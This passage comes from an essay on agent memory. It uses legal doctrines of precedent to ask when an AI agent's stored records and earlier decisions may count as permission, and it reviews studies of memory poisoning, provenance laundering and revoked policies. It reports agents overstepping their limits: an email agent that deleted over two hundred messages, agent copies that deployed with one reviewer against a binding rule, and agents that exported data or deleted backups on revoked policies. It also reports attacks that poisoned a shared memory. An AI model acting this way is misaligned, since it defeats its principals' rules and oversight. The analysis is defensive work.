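Binding force makes most sense when the principal doesn't want the agent to reopen a question. A model can find something unusual about almost any claim, and a persistent customer will help it do so. If the manager has decided that four days is enough, or that the agent must never refund gift cards, she won't want a clever argument to change the answer. Binding force also makes it worth deciding the first case carefully, because the decision will settle many later ones. But nobody took that care over Ana's refund. If that decision were binding, the agent would have made company policy without anyone's approval.

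The intermediate degree resembles the rule for US agencies that change their position. Ben gets the same answer as Ana unless there is a reason to treat him differently, and the agent can correct a mistake without waiting for a manager. Managers can also see from the explanations where the agent's practice is changing. For claims under a vague policy, this seems the best of the three.

Some reasons for departing from an earlier decision should count for more than others. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that overruling precedents leads to unstable rules that rarely become efficient, which they see as a reason for courts to prefer distinguishing. If the agent refuses Ben because he gave the wrong address, it adds a relevant fact to the earlier decision. If it refuses him only because four days now seems short, another copy of the agent may switch back next week. Since a model can easily produce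 an explanation, requiring one will achieve little unless somebody reads the explanations and rejects the bad ones.

An agent does best to treat its earlier decisions as evidence, rather than as binding, when it can easily recheck the answer and no one has relied on the old one. Most of what an agent learns about its tools meets both conditions. This approach also prevents the agent from making rules for itself, and the agent repeats an old mistake only if it still looks right. However, customers with identical claims may get different answers.

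The experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests that calling a record evidence doesn't ensure that a model will treat it as evidence. The agent would also have to recognize when a decision merely copies an earlier one. If thirteen of the fourteen deployments repeated the first, the fourteen together contain at most one judgment that a single reviewer is enough.

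## Deciding and recording the authority of a stored record

To decide how much weight an earlier decision deserves, an agent needs to know who made it and whether it copied another decision. Memory systems often lose this information when they condense a history into short records. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes an email agent that had an instruction to check with its owner before acting. In February 2026 the agent lost that instruction when it compressed its context, and it then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

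### How records lose their sources

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often consolidation hides where a claim came from. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, appeared in August 2026 and contains 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user makes it in only one.

In one pair, a user asks about the cancellation policy for a reservation. In the first version, she mentions that her home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, she doesn't mention it, but the policy lookup tool also returns a third-party report that she lives there. A memory system may condense both versions into "The user's home city is Asterhaven." If a later task requires her home city, the agent should use the record in the first case but not in the second. But because the record's text is the same in both cases,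 the agent can't use it to tell them apart.

The benchmark uses three labels for what a record may support:

- Authorized: the record can establish a fact about the user, a preference, a decision or an instruction.
- Attested: a trusted source made the claim, but the claim doesn't show what the user wants. A calendar can attest that Tuesday at three is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then.
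- Unendorsed: the agent may keep the claim as background, but needs the user's approval before it acts on it.

The labels concern permitted use, not truth. The report about Asterhaven could be correct and still be Unendorsed.

Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from existing memory products, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system gave at least one claim more authority than its source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unauthorized claims. On average, the systems upgraded 18% of these claims, kept 8% with their limits intact and omitted 74%. They therefore removed the limits from about two-thirds of the unauthorized claims they stored.

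In a separate test, seven models received one record each and a task that depended on it. This is how often they acted on the claim:

| What the record contained | User had not authorized the claim | User had authorized it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
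| The claim, with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with its source in words and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. A general warning made them more cautious about everything, including what the user had actually said. Describing the source in words helped a little, but only the label made them selectively cautious. The results were worst for the assistant's own suggestions, which the models treated as the user's decisions in 68% of cases, and in 63% even when the record named the assistant as the source. The correct label reduced the 68% to 18%. These suggestions are the closest the benchmark comes to testing an agent that relies on its own earlier choices.

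However, the system also needs a way to assign the labels. In the last test, one model identified the message that each stored claim came from, and ordinary code turned the speaker's role into a label. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on authorized tasks stayed about the same, at 39.7% and 40.0%. Success was low partly because the system had never stored 94 of the 350 claims that users made.

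The observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, because all 350 pairs come from 50 base conversations. The data set aside for a final check contained only 70 pairs. Zhan and colleagues ran each case once and adapted the products' instructions to a common format instead of running the products themselves.

The labeling rule is also crude. It makes everything a user says Authorized, everything the assistant says Attested and everything a tool returns Unendorsed. Even a reliable calendar therefore gets the lowest label, and an intern has as much authority as the head of the company. Zhan and colleagues say each deployment can set its own labeling policy, so a company could add ranks, but they didn't test that.

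### Binding authority to origin

Much of the work on this problem comes from computer security and aims to stop outsiders from planting claims that the agent later treats as its owner's wishes. The same measures can prevent honest mistakes, because an agent's own summaries can also hide where a claim came from.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) fixes a record's authority when the agent writes it. The surrounding software, not the model, records the channel through which the content arrived. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform it, and outside content can do neither. Anything the agent derives from outside content keeps that low status, even if the agent rewrites the text.

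In Louck's system, a record gains authority only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user gives a fresh approval, which covers one specific action and expires once the agent has used it. Repetition doesn't add authority, so even a thousand notes in which the agent concludes that one reviewer is enough couldn't authorize a deployment.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply a similar rule to each claim within a record. If a record $m$ contains a claim $q$, and the observations $o$ support that claim, then

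$$\text{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min\{\text{auth}(o) : o \text{ supports } q\}$$

A claim has no more authority than its weakest source, unless the platform has recorded an approval that covers it. Suppose a note reads "payment changes need two reviewers; other changes need one". If the first half came from a manager and the second from a web page, the two halves have different authority. The authority an action requires depends on its risk. An agent can look something up based on outside content, but it needs the user's confirmation to spend money or change a password.

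Both designs rely on the platform to identify sources correctly, and they miss some errors that don't involve the source. In an example from Cerruti and colleagues, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from one supplier, and later limits this to lunches. A stored record that left out the later limit would still cite the manager's real approval, so it would pass a check of origin despite being wrong about what the manager now allows.

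### Limiting authority by kind and scope

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, add two further limits. Each stored claim has a kind, an authority and a scope. The five kinds, from weakest to strongest, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Authority is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish, so a document can establish only a description of what it contains. The claim then works at the lower of the two levels:

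$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c))$$

Here $\kappa$ is the claim's kind and $\alpha$ its authority. If an agent finds "one reviewer is enough" in an old deployment log, the claim's kind is a rule, but the log gives it only the authority of a description. The agent can use the record to help answer "How did we deploy last month?" but not "How many reviewers do I need?", which calls for a rule. The claim's authority can rise only if the principal explicitly asks to keep the claim, and only up to the kind the principal asked for.

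Scope limits whom a claim can affect, so what one user says has authority only over that user. Li and colleagues tested this on an agent that used a memory shared by several users to answer questions about patient records. One user was trying to misdirect another's queries. These attempts led the agent to run code for the wrong patient 44% of the time without the scope check and never with it.

The finer distinctions seem to preserve more of memory's usefulness. In tests with GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem reduced successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.6% and correctly answered from 86% of the items users had asked the agent to remember. Louck's method blocked attacks about as well but kept only 10% of those items, because users often asked the agent to remember something while it was also reading outside content. Louck reports no loss of legitimate use on his own benchmark, so the loss depends heavily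 on what the tests contain. Li and colleagues, who ran the comparison, were also testing a rival's method.

SAFE-Mem still relies on a model to judge what kind of claim a question calls for. The model agreed with the researchers' labels 94% of the time on whether a question needs more than a description. What the agent infers from its principal's words is a harder problem, because a claim extracted only from those words takes on the principal's authority. If a manager writes "get this out tonight" and the model extracts "one reviewer is enough", the record could carry the manager's authority for something she never said. Louck's rule that an agent's own notes can only inform seems safer, since the agents that Liang and colleagues studied routinely wrote notes broader than the user's instruction.

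### Checking authority before usefulness

A memory system usually ranks records by how useful they look. If it only subtracts a penalty from the scores of records without authority, a very relevant one can still outrank a permitted record. For example, if usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.6, a forbidden record that scores 0.95 drops to 0.35 and ranks above a permitted one that scores 0.3.

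*Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) compared penalizing forbidden records in the ranking with removing them before ranking the rest. The test used 185 questions about information that users had updated or deleted. Removal kept every old value out of the answers, while the best penalty kept out only 71%. Removal didn't reduce the amount of current information either, as answers included 92% of current values with removal and 90% with the penalty. The error rate, which averages the share of current values missing and the share of old values included, was 4.0% with removal and 19.7% with the penalty.

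This is a small result, because Shu used one model with 8 billion parameters, supplied the correct labels in advance, and designed the test after the originally planned one turned out to be flawed. Part of the gain may also come from the room that removal frees in the prompt. But Li and colleagues found a similar effect on GPT-4o-mini. Successful attacks rose from 6.2% to 19.6% when they showed the model forbidden records marked as mere descriptions instead of withholding them.

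Whether an agent excludes a record should depend on the question it's answering, though. Deployments that nobody approved are still evidence about whether single review leads to outages, so the agent can use them for that question and exclude them when deciding what it's allowed to do.

### The fields a record needs

Labels for source, kind and scope cover only part of what a court or an arbitrator would ask, and some memory systems store more. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that keeps each lesson with the conditions for using or avoiding it. The record format in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) requires a category, a confidence level, a short scope and one claim. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a model assesses each record's kind, subject, reliability and timing, and a fixed policy then determines how the agent may use it.

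The legal doctrines suggest eight fields for any record that an agent might use as permission:

| Field | Legal reason for it | Closest thing in existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Decider and rank | Lower courts can't overrule higher ones, and an agent can't widen its own authority | Louck and Li and colleagues store the source, but not its rank |
| Facts relied on | A later decider needs them to distinguish the case | Conditions of use in *Remembering Is Not Enough* |
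| Reason | It determines how far a precedent reaches and when a practice has lost its basis | No equivalent |
| Scope | A waiver or practice covers only similar situations | Conditions of use, or the person concerned in Li and colleagues |
| Who knew and could object | Silence counts as acceptance only with knowledge and a chance to object | No equivalent |
| Number of separate decisions | Copies add no new judgment | Louck requires independent confirmation, but stores no count |
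| No-precedent mark | Unpublished opinions and some settlements limit their own later use | No equivalent |
| Expiry | Interim orders and emergency exceptions are temporary | Xu, Xiao and colleagues allow for it, but did not test it |

Rank, the count of separate decisions and the entries with no equivalent are all inferences from law. None of these systems' evaluations shows whether an agent with all eight fields would make better decisions. The gap extends beyond these designs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on governing its use.

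The existing fields can also mislead. A memory agent that follows the format in *Grounding Agent Memory* may mark its own conclusion as a "policy" with "high" confidence, even though nobody with power over the policy has seen that conclusion. The rating shows how sure the agent is, not whether anyone with authority agreed. The format's instructions do include a useful warning that a successful task doesn't prove every assumption behind it.

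*Remembering Is Not Enough* tells the model to replace names and specific values with general descriptions so that a lesson applies more widely. This suits lessons about methods, but it removes the details that would let a later reader distinguish one deployment from another. The memory should keep the original facts next to the general version. The paper also tells the model not to use a later outcome to invent reasoning that wasn't available when the agent acted. This rule is worth copying, and a developer can enforce it by saving the agent's reason before the deployment runs.

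Software should fill in as many fields as it can. It already has data on who pressed the approval button, when, and which earlier records the agent had retrieved. The model has to supply the reason and the relevant facts, and a person with the necessary power should set the no-precedent mark and the expiry date.

Structure alone won't keep a record accurate. Cerruti and colleagues found that when models updated permission records step by step, later agents took 28% of the actions they should have refused if the records were structured, and 15% if they were free text. Both figures were about 1% when the model wrote the memory from the whole history at once. When a structured memory wrongly permitted an action, agents took it 99% of the time. Filling in eight fields for every record would also waste effort. A note about the name of a calendar field doesn't need them, because the agent can check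 the calendar.

### The fourteen deployments

Suppose the company's written rule still requires two reviewers for every deployment. Only the head of engineering can change the rule, but the on-call manager can approve an exception for a particular deployment in an emergency. One night the company's website went down for six hours. With the fields filled in, the fourteen single-reviewer deployments fall into three groups:

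- Copies of the agent made nine during the outage. The first copy wrote that waiting for another reviewer would take too long, and each of the others cited the first.
- The on-call manager approved three the same night and gave the outage as his reason.
- Two took place on ordinary days, and their records name no approver.

The fifteenth deployment is a routine change to the checkout page on a day when everything works. Without the fields, the agent would see fourteen successes and no failures.

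#### Precedent

The agent's nine deployments contain at most one decision, because eight of them only repeat the first. By the earlier calculation, those eight add no evidence. In the first deployment, the agent did consider the question, but it went against a rule that bound it and had no power to make an exception, so its decision is not binding.

The manager's three approvals are much better precedents because he had the power to make them and gave a reason. In Horty's reason model, that reason contains one factor, the outage. The approvals would therefore require another exception only if the new case also involved an outage, and the fifteenth deployment doesn't. Even if he had given no reason, the result model wouldn't require an exception either, since the outage was among the facts that favored one in the earlier cases.

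The two deployments with no approver listed are not evidence of a decision. Somebody may have approved them and the name may have been lost from the log, but an agent shouldn't guess. Xu, Xiao and colleagues likewise assign the lowest level of trust when information about a source is missing.

#### Course of performance

An agent has no contract with its company, so this doctrine applies only by analogy. The agent's deployments correspond to the performance, and the company is the party that might have accepted it. Fourteen deployments are plenty, so whether the company accepted them depends mostly on who knew about them.

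Nobody in charge knew about the nine deployments when they happened, and there is no evidence that anyone knew about the two later ones. The manager knew about three and accepted them. At most, those three suggest that the company accepts a single reviewer during an outage. That could be an exception to the written rule, much as Shell's price protection was to its posted price. Single review for routine deployments would contradict the rule outright, so the written rule would prevail.

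#### Past practice

Arbitrators would probably reject all fourteen. Twelve took place in one night, which isn't an extended period, and the other two are too few to form a pattern. The manager regarded one reviewer as acceptable in an emergency, not as the proper way to deploy. His view also couldn't bind the whole company, since Mittenthal requires the agreement behind a practice to be as wide as the practice. The reason for the exception also ended once the website was working again.

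#### Where the tests differ

All three tests require two reviewers for the fifteenth deployment. They come apart if the facts change:

| Situation | Precedent | Course of performance | Past practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, with the fourteen records above | Two reviewers | Two reviewers | Two reviewers |
| A second outage | The manager has a good reason to allow one, but the agent must ask him | Arguably one, if the manager could waive the rule for later outages | Two, unless the manager makes another exception |
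| The head of engineering has read about single-reviewer deployments every week for a year and never objected | Two, because silence isn't a decision | Probably one, until she gives notice | Probably two, since clear words ordinarily prevail |

In the second outage, precedent guides how the manager uses his power again, but it doesn't transfer that power to the agent. If the agent generalizes his three approvals into "during outages, one reviewer is enough", it leaves out the requirement that the manager agree.

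In the third situation, the copied deployments matter even though they counted for nothing as precedents, because course of performance depends on what the head of engineering knew and accepted, not on how carefully the agent thought about each deployment. If she saw and tolerated fifty copies, she could therefore have waived the second review, although the agent exercised judgment only once. Even the arbitrator, who would probably uphold the written rule, would expect her to give notice before punishing anybody for breaking it.

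The agent can ask her whether the rule still applies and get a second review in the meantime, without settling this disagreement between the doctrines. An unnecessary review takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, but wrongly skipping one may let a mistake reach the checkout page.

The fields also affect what the agent finds. If a search returned three of the fourteen records at random, there would be a 45% chance that none was an approval by the manager. If the memory stored the nine linked deployments as one decision with eight repetitions, it would hold six entries, and the chance would fall to 5%. Real searches favor records similar to the query instead of drawing at random, so near-identical copies could crowd out everything else even more easily.

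### Silence in a long log

Managers who have access to the agent's log and say nothing about its thousands of entries don't necessarily know what the agent did. If a developer gave every manager access and had the software list them all in the field for who knew and could object, then after a few months without objections the company would appear to have consented to everything the agent had done.

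The objection is right. Suppose the fourteen deployments are among 3,000 entries. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take more than eight hours. A manager who read 50 entries chosen at random would have about a 21% chance of seeing any of the fourteen. Even if she saw one, she couldn't tell from "deployed release, 1 approval" that a rule required two.

Some legal doctrines accept less than actual knowledge. A trade usage can bind a company that has never heard of it, and Mittenthal would accept that a union's representatives should have known of a practice. A manager whose job is to read an agent's log is in a different position, because the agent produces the log itself and can write faster than anybody can read. If entries that she should have read counted as knowledge, the agent could gain authority just by writing more entries. It can also easily ask her directly, which a fabric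 buyer could hardly do with an entire trade.

The field should therefore record that the agent notified a particular person, not that she had access. The notice should name the rule and the departure from it, such as "I have deployed fourteen times with one reviewer. The policy requires two. Should I continue?" The record would contain the question, the date she saw it and her answer. If she doesn't answer, the field stays empty, unless she agreed beforehand that silence means yes, as the owner of the dental clinic arguably did.

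People who get fifty requests a day start to approve them without reading, so an agent should ask only when it has departed from a written rule or is about to use its own records as permission. A record of what the person saw when asked would help a later reader judge whether they considered the request or approved it by reflex.

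## Keeping revoked records out of later decisions

Suppose the head of engineering answers the agent's question by saying that every deployment needs two reviewers. The agent's memory still contains the statement "one reviewer is enough", which has to stop influencing deployments.

### Deletion, overwriting and soft revocation

A memory system can delete the old record, overwrite it with the new rule, or use soft revocation, which marks the old record as invalid and stores the new rule separately.

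Deletion is the right choice for a password that the agent stored by mistake, but deleting a revoked rule destroys information that somebody may need later. If an auditor asks why a release in March had only one reviewer, the answer depends on which rule was in force then. If only the new rule remains, a release that complied at the time looks like a violation. Overwriting the old rule has the same drawback unless the system keeps earlier versions.

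Courts have further reasons to keep precedents they no longer follow. A precedent can bind again if the decision that appeared to overrule it had no power to do so, and lawyers still cite *Chevron* for its holding about air pollution. An agent could likewise need an old rule again, for example if a manager reinstates it. But keeping revoked records is safe only if the mark on them stops the agent from acting on them.

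### Five memory systems with a revoked policy

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) kept revoked records out of later decisions. In eight of the nine scenarios, a revoked policy allowed something that the current policy prohibited, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, deleting backups or deploying with only one reviewer's approval. Instead of a policy, the ninth used a stored instruction to grant access.

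Shen and colleagues put the old and new records into each store, asked an ordinary question and passed the search results to an agent, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent saw the records' text but not their dates or status, a setup they describe as the standard way to build such applications. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models.

The records entered the store in one of two ways. Either the researchers wrote them in the system's own format, or they supplied plain text and left the system to work out that one policy had replaced the other. Revocation failed in three ways:

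- The system never recorded it. Given plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both policies in all nine scenarios and marked neither.
- The system recorded it but hid the mark. Zep noticed the revocation in six of the nine scenarios, but didn't pass the mark on to the application, which therefore couldn't filter by it.
- The system recorded it, exposed the mark and returned the old policy anyway. Graphiti did this by default. The other case was mem0, but only after the researchers switched off a filter that it normally applies.

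The default filter in mem0 worked whenever the old policy carried a mark, and langmem and cognee deleted the old policy when Shen and colleagues loaded it directly. The researchers therefore go too far when they write in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default. But all five systems failed at least some of the time when they had to detect the change themselves.

On Graphiti and the altered version of mem0, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials. Agents that never saw the revoked policy didn't take it once in 2,430 trials. The researchers also tried several defenses:

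| Defense | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check that blocks actions contrary to current policy | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads anything | 0% |

The instruction did little because the agent, like someone reading *Humphrey's* without a citator, couldn't tell which policy had been superseded. The researchers gave the check on actions the text of the revoked policies, which no real deployment would have. The filter needs no judgment from the model, but every application has to apply it at every read. On mem0, a single setting made the difference between no unsafe actions and 341 in 810 trials.

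A label showing where a record came from, as in Louck's design, wouldn't solve this problem, because the organization really did adopt the old policy.

In the deployment scenario, agents approved the release on one review in 140 of 180 trials. Rates in the other scenarios ranged from 94% for exporting personal data to zero for deleting audit logs. In five scenarios the system prompt also prohibited the unsafe action, and agents took it in 13% of those trials, compared with 81% in the other four. These results don't show that the prohibition caused the whole difference, because those five scenarios included actions that a model would probably refuse anyway, and the researchers never ran the same scenario with and without the prohibition.

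The prohibition also failed in one scenario, where agents deleted the backups in 46% of trials. The rule in the prompt allowed an exception with written approval from the head of information security, and the revoked policy was written to take precedence over other rules. Either feature could explain the result.

All nine models made the mistake, at rates from 15% (Grok-4-Fast) to 60% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). GPT-5.5's rate was 33%. Shen and colleagues found no relation between a model's general capability and its error rate, which makes sense if the search results lacked the information the models needed.

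### Why the old policy ranked first

In every scenario, both exposed systems ranked the revoked policy above its replacement. These systems represent the meaning of the question and of each record as lists of numbers, then return the records closest to the question. Shen and colleagues suggest that old policies tend to use more absolute wording, such as "must be blocked" where the new ones use "are monitored", and that similarity search ranks such wording higher.

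This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by rewording the policies. They also wrote the policies themselves, and both systems used the same model to measure similarity, so the agreement between the systems is weaker evidence than it looks.

The stores were also tiny. Graphiti's searches could return up to ten records, but when the researchers loaded the policies directly, the searches returned about six on average, which was probably everything in the store. The agents therefore saw the old policy and the new one together. In a store with thousands of records, a search could return the old policy and miss its replacement.

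### Finding what replaced a document

Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, studies this second problem. In his example, a security engineer asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The best match is the original notice of the flaw, which reports that no fix is available. The release note for the patch, published two months later, uses different words, such as "fixed in version 4.17.12", and ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents.

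A better measure of similarity doesn't fix this, because the old notice is more similar to the question. In one family of similarity models that Bacellar tested on such questions, the largest found the patch note less often than the smallest.

He argues that the system needs a second step. It first uses similarity to find the old document, then follows a link to whatever superseded it. Let $d \leadsto d'$ mean that $d'$ supersedes $d$, either directly or through a chain of other documents. For a set $A$ of documents that the search found, the closure adds everything that supersedes any of them:

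$$\text{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d \leadsto d' \text{ for some } d \in A\}$$

The frontier of a set $S$ keeps only the documents that nothing else in the set supersedes:

$$\text{front}(S) = \{d \in S : \text{no } d' \in S \text{ has } d \leadsto d'\}$$

Suppose a company has issued three memos, each replacing the one before:

- $d_1$ (2023): "One reviewer may approve a deployment."
- $d_2$ (2024): "Releases require two approvals."
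- $d_3$ (2026): "Change control: two engineers sign off, one of them from another team."

The agent searches for "Can one reviewer approve a deployment?" and finds only $d_1$. The closure of $\{d_1\}$ is $\{d_1, d_2, d_3\}$, and its frontier is $\{d_3\}$, so the agent should follow $d_3$, the 2026 memo.

Taking the frontier without the closure gives the wrong answer. Nothing in $\{d_1\}$ supersedes $d_1$, so the 2023 memo would remain in the frontier. If the search had found $d_1$ and $d_2$, the agent would follow the 2024 memo, which is also out of date. Filtering by revocation marks would remove both old memos, but if the search missed $d_3$, the agent would have no rule to follow.

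Bacellar tested the idea on three collections. The scores are the share of questions for which the replacement was among the first five results:

| Collection | Keyword search | Similarity search | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 pairs of Supreme Court opinions | 0.893 | 0.172 | 0.926 |
| 159 security notices and their patches | 0.138 | 0.270 | 0.975 |
| 500 drug labels and recall notices | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.774 |

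The Supreme Court questions asked whether a named case, such as *Plessy v. Ferguson*, was still good law. The two-step method raised the score from 0.172 to 0.926, but a simple keyword search scored 0.893, which is within the margin of error. Keyword search did about as well because an opinion that overrules a case mentions it by name.

The drug results are better evidence for the second step. The questions included the condition a drug treats, while recall notices are about batches and contamination, so neither ordinary search found the notices. The two-step method still failed on almost a quarter of the questions, because several drugs treat the same condition and the first step sometimes found the wrong label.

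However, the index already linked each old document to its replacement, so the two-step scores only measure how often the first step found the old document. They show that such links are valuable, but not how to create them, which requires a person or system to work out what each new document replaces.

### Recognizing an overruling

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether language models could do that for the Supreme Court. They used 236 pairs of cases from the *Constitution Annotated*, in each of which a majority had explicitly overruled the older decision. Five models received the full text of the newer case, typically about 17,600 words long, and did three tasks. The two best models had these scores:

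| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name every case that this one overruled | 73% | 71% |
| Confirm that it overruled a particular case | 42% | 75% |
| Reject the claim that the older case overruled the newer one | 100% | 100% |

The last task requires only a comparison of dates. On the first task, models sometimes named one overruled case when there were two, named a case that the opinion only cited, or gave an answer that appeared nowhere in the text. GPT-5 got 82% right for overrulings since 1954 but 35% for those before 1882, though there were only 17 of these older ones.

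On the second task, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times, while Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini's failures are easier to manage in a memory system, because the system can send an "unknown" to a person, whereas a wrong "false" leaves the old rule in force without anybody noticing. Because the correct answer on that task was always "true", the scores don't show how often a model would report an overruling that never happened.

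These results are for models from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some of their findings may become obsolete. A newer benchmark, *Validate Your Authority* (2026), tests finer distinctions, such as whether a later case overruled, criticized or distinguished an earlier one. Another, *CaseFacts* (2026), includes a category of overruled claims, but a model found the candidates by looking for contradictions between cases. That is a looser standard than the Court's own statement, since two decisions can conflict without either overruling the other. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes the automatic detection of overturned cases as an unresolved research problem, which is partly why its search tool uses legal briefs and internal documents.

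A company can make the task much easier than it is for the Supreme Court. When the head of engineering changes a rule, the software can show her the existing records on the subject and have her mark which ones the new rule replaces. This links the new rule to the old records, so a model doesn't have to infer the connection from thousands of words.

### When the list of replacements has gaps

Even a careful company will miss some links. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how models behave in that situation by having them check whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, usually with a line from a list of replacements. With a correct list, four models together caught 191 of 192 outdated citations.

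The researchers then removed half of the 48 replacements from the list. This is how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught:

| Model | No list | List reads "in force" | List reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the list is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
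| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the incomplete list than with no list. "No replacement recorded" was true, but the models seemed to treat it as a sign that the old standard was current. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of the models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced, compared with none with the list alone.

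The test covers one kind of document and few items, but agent memory has the same ambiguity. Someone may have confirmed an unmarked record as current, or nobody may have checked it. Shen and colleagues note that none of the five systems they tested distinguishes between the two. A useful record would therefore include the date someone last confirmed it. These experiments don't show whether models would take that date into account.

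### Revocation by counting

Another approach is to let the agent revoke a record when the evidence turns against it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory that does this. It calls its stored records "precedents" and files each one under a subject. New evidence on the subject counts either for the record or against it. After $s$ supporting and $f$ conflicting observations, the estimated chance that the record is still valid is

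$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before any evidence, so a record starts at one half. TEPA revokes a record when $q$ falls below 0.3 and there have been at least five observations.

This rule reacts slowly to change, and the more useful a record has been, the longer the agent would keep following it after it stopped being true. A record with six supports still has $q = 7/23 \approx 0.304$ after fifteen contradictions and falls below the threshold only after the sixteenth, at $7/24 \approx 0.292$. A record with a hundred supports would need 235 contradictions.

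TEPA therefore also checks recent outcomes separately. Once a subject has at least three, TEPA revokes the record if their success rate is below 0.34. If it counts only the last three, two failures are enough to revoke a record, however good it was before. Revoked records go into an archive that ordinary searches don't cover, and TEPA can restore a record if later evidence supports it.

In the main test, the tool that worked for a task changed without notice, so a method the agent remembered began to fail. During that phase, an agent that kept every record active succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory and 95% for TEPA. The results were nearly the same when the tasks involved real files. When the researchers turned off revocation, TEPA's score also fell to 21%.

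Simple overwriting did no better than keeping everything, because in this test it replaced a record only after a new method had succeeded. While the agent kept trying the old method, it had nothing to overwrite the record with. Revocation helped by removing the old method before the agent knew what should replace it.

These tests used deterministic programs in place of a language model, so the 95% measures how quickly TEPA's rules remove an outdated record and is weak evidence of how a model would behave with the same memory. When a language model answered questions about updated facts, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89%, while keeping every record active scored 58%. TEPA failed on questions that required combining several facts (4%) and on very long histories (0%). In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA with extra validation did about as well overall as having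 no memory.

TEPA also depends on detecting failures. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, an agent that counted the calendar service's confirmations as successes would have treated each mistake as support for the old record.

Overruling works differently, because it depends on which court decides, not on how many decisions disagree. *Humphrey's* stood for 91 years until one Supreme Court decision overruled it. Trial judges couldn't have overruled it by disagreeing with it sixteen times.

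Counting gives the wrong answer about the fourteen deployments for the same reason. If each one supports the record "one reviewer is enough", then $q = 15/16 \approx 0.94$. The head of engineering's statement that every deployment needs two reviewers would count as one contradiction and lower $q$ to $15/17 \approx 0.88$. The recent outcomes would still be mostly favorable, so the record would stay active. And if every uneventful single-reviewer deployment counted against the two-reviewer rule, an agent that kept breaking the rule would eventually revoke it, even if nobody had withdrawn it.

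### Who may revoke a record

How a record should be revoked depends on what kind of authority it has. If the record states a fact about a tool, the agent can check the tool and revoke the record on its own. If it states a user's preference, the user can change it. Only someone with power over a rule can revoke it, although evidence can be a reason to ask that person to reconsider.

There should be one exception, for permissions. An agent that doubts whether it may still deploy with one reviewer can stop doing so and ask. It shouldn't drop the two-reviewer rule because of a similar doubt, since a mistake there would remove a safeguard. A record that the on-call manager approved three deployments during the outage remains true even if the head of engineering decides that those approvals no longer justify similar exceptions.

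Many systems instead treat the newest statement as the valid one. Shen and colleagues built a guard between the agent and its memory that removes records marked as revoked, then looks for conflicting pairs and withholds the older record in each. When the old policy had no mark, the guard reduced unsafe actions from 24 to 0 in 810 trials on the altered version of mem0. But across all the tests with plain text, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

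On a system that supplied no dates, an early version of the guard treated the order of the search results as chronological. It therefore kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. When the final version can't date the records, it keeps both and reports the conflict so that the application can refer it to someone.

Even correct dates don't show who had the power to make a change. If an intern writes "one reviewer is fine" a week after the head of engineering's decision, a system that favors newer records would withhold the head's decision and keep the intern's message. In the example of six precedents, a County Court decided the most recent case, and that decision bound nobody. The system should therefore store each revocation as a separate decision, along with who made it and their rank. If that person lacked the power to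 revoke the record, the system can restore it from the archive.

### What notice should contain

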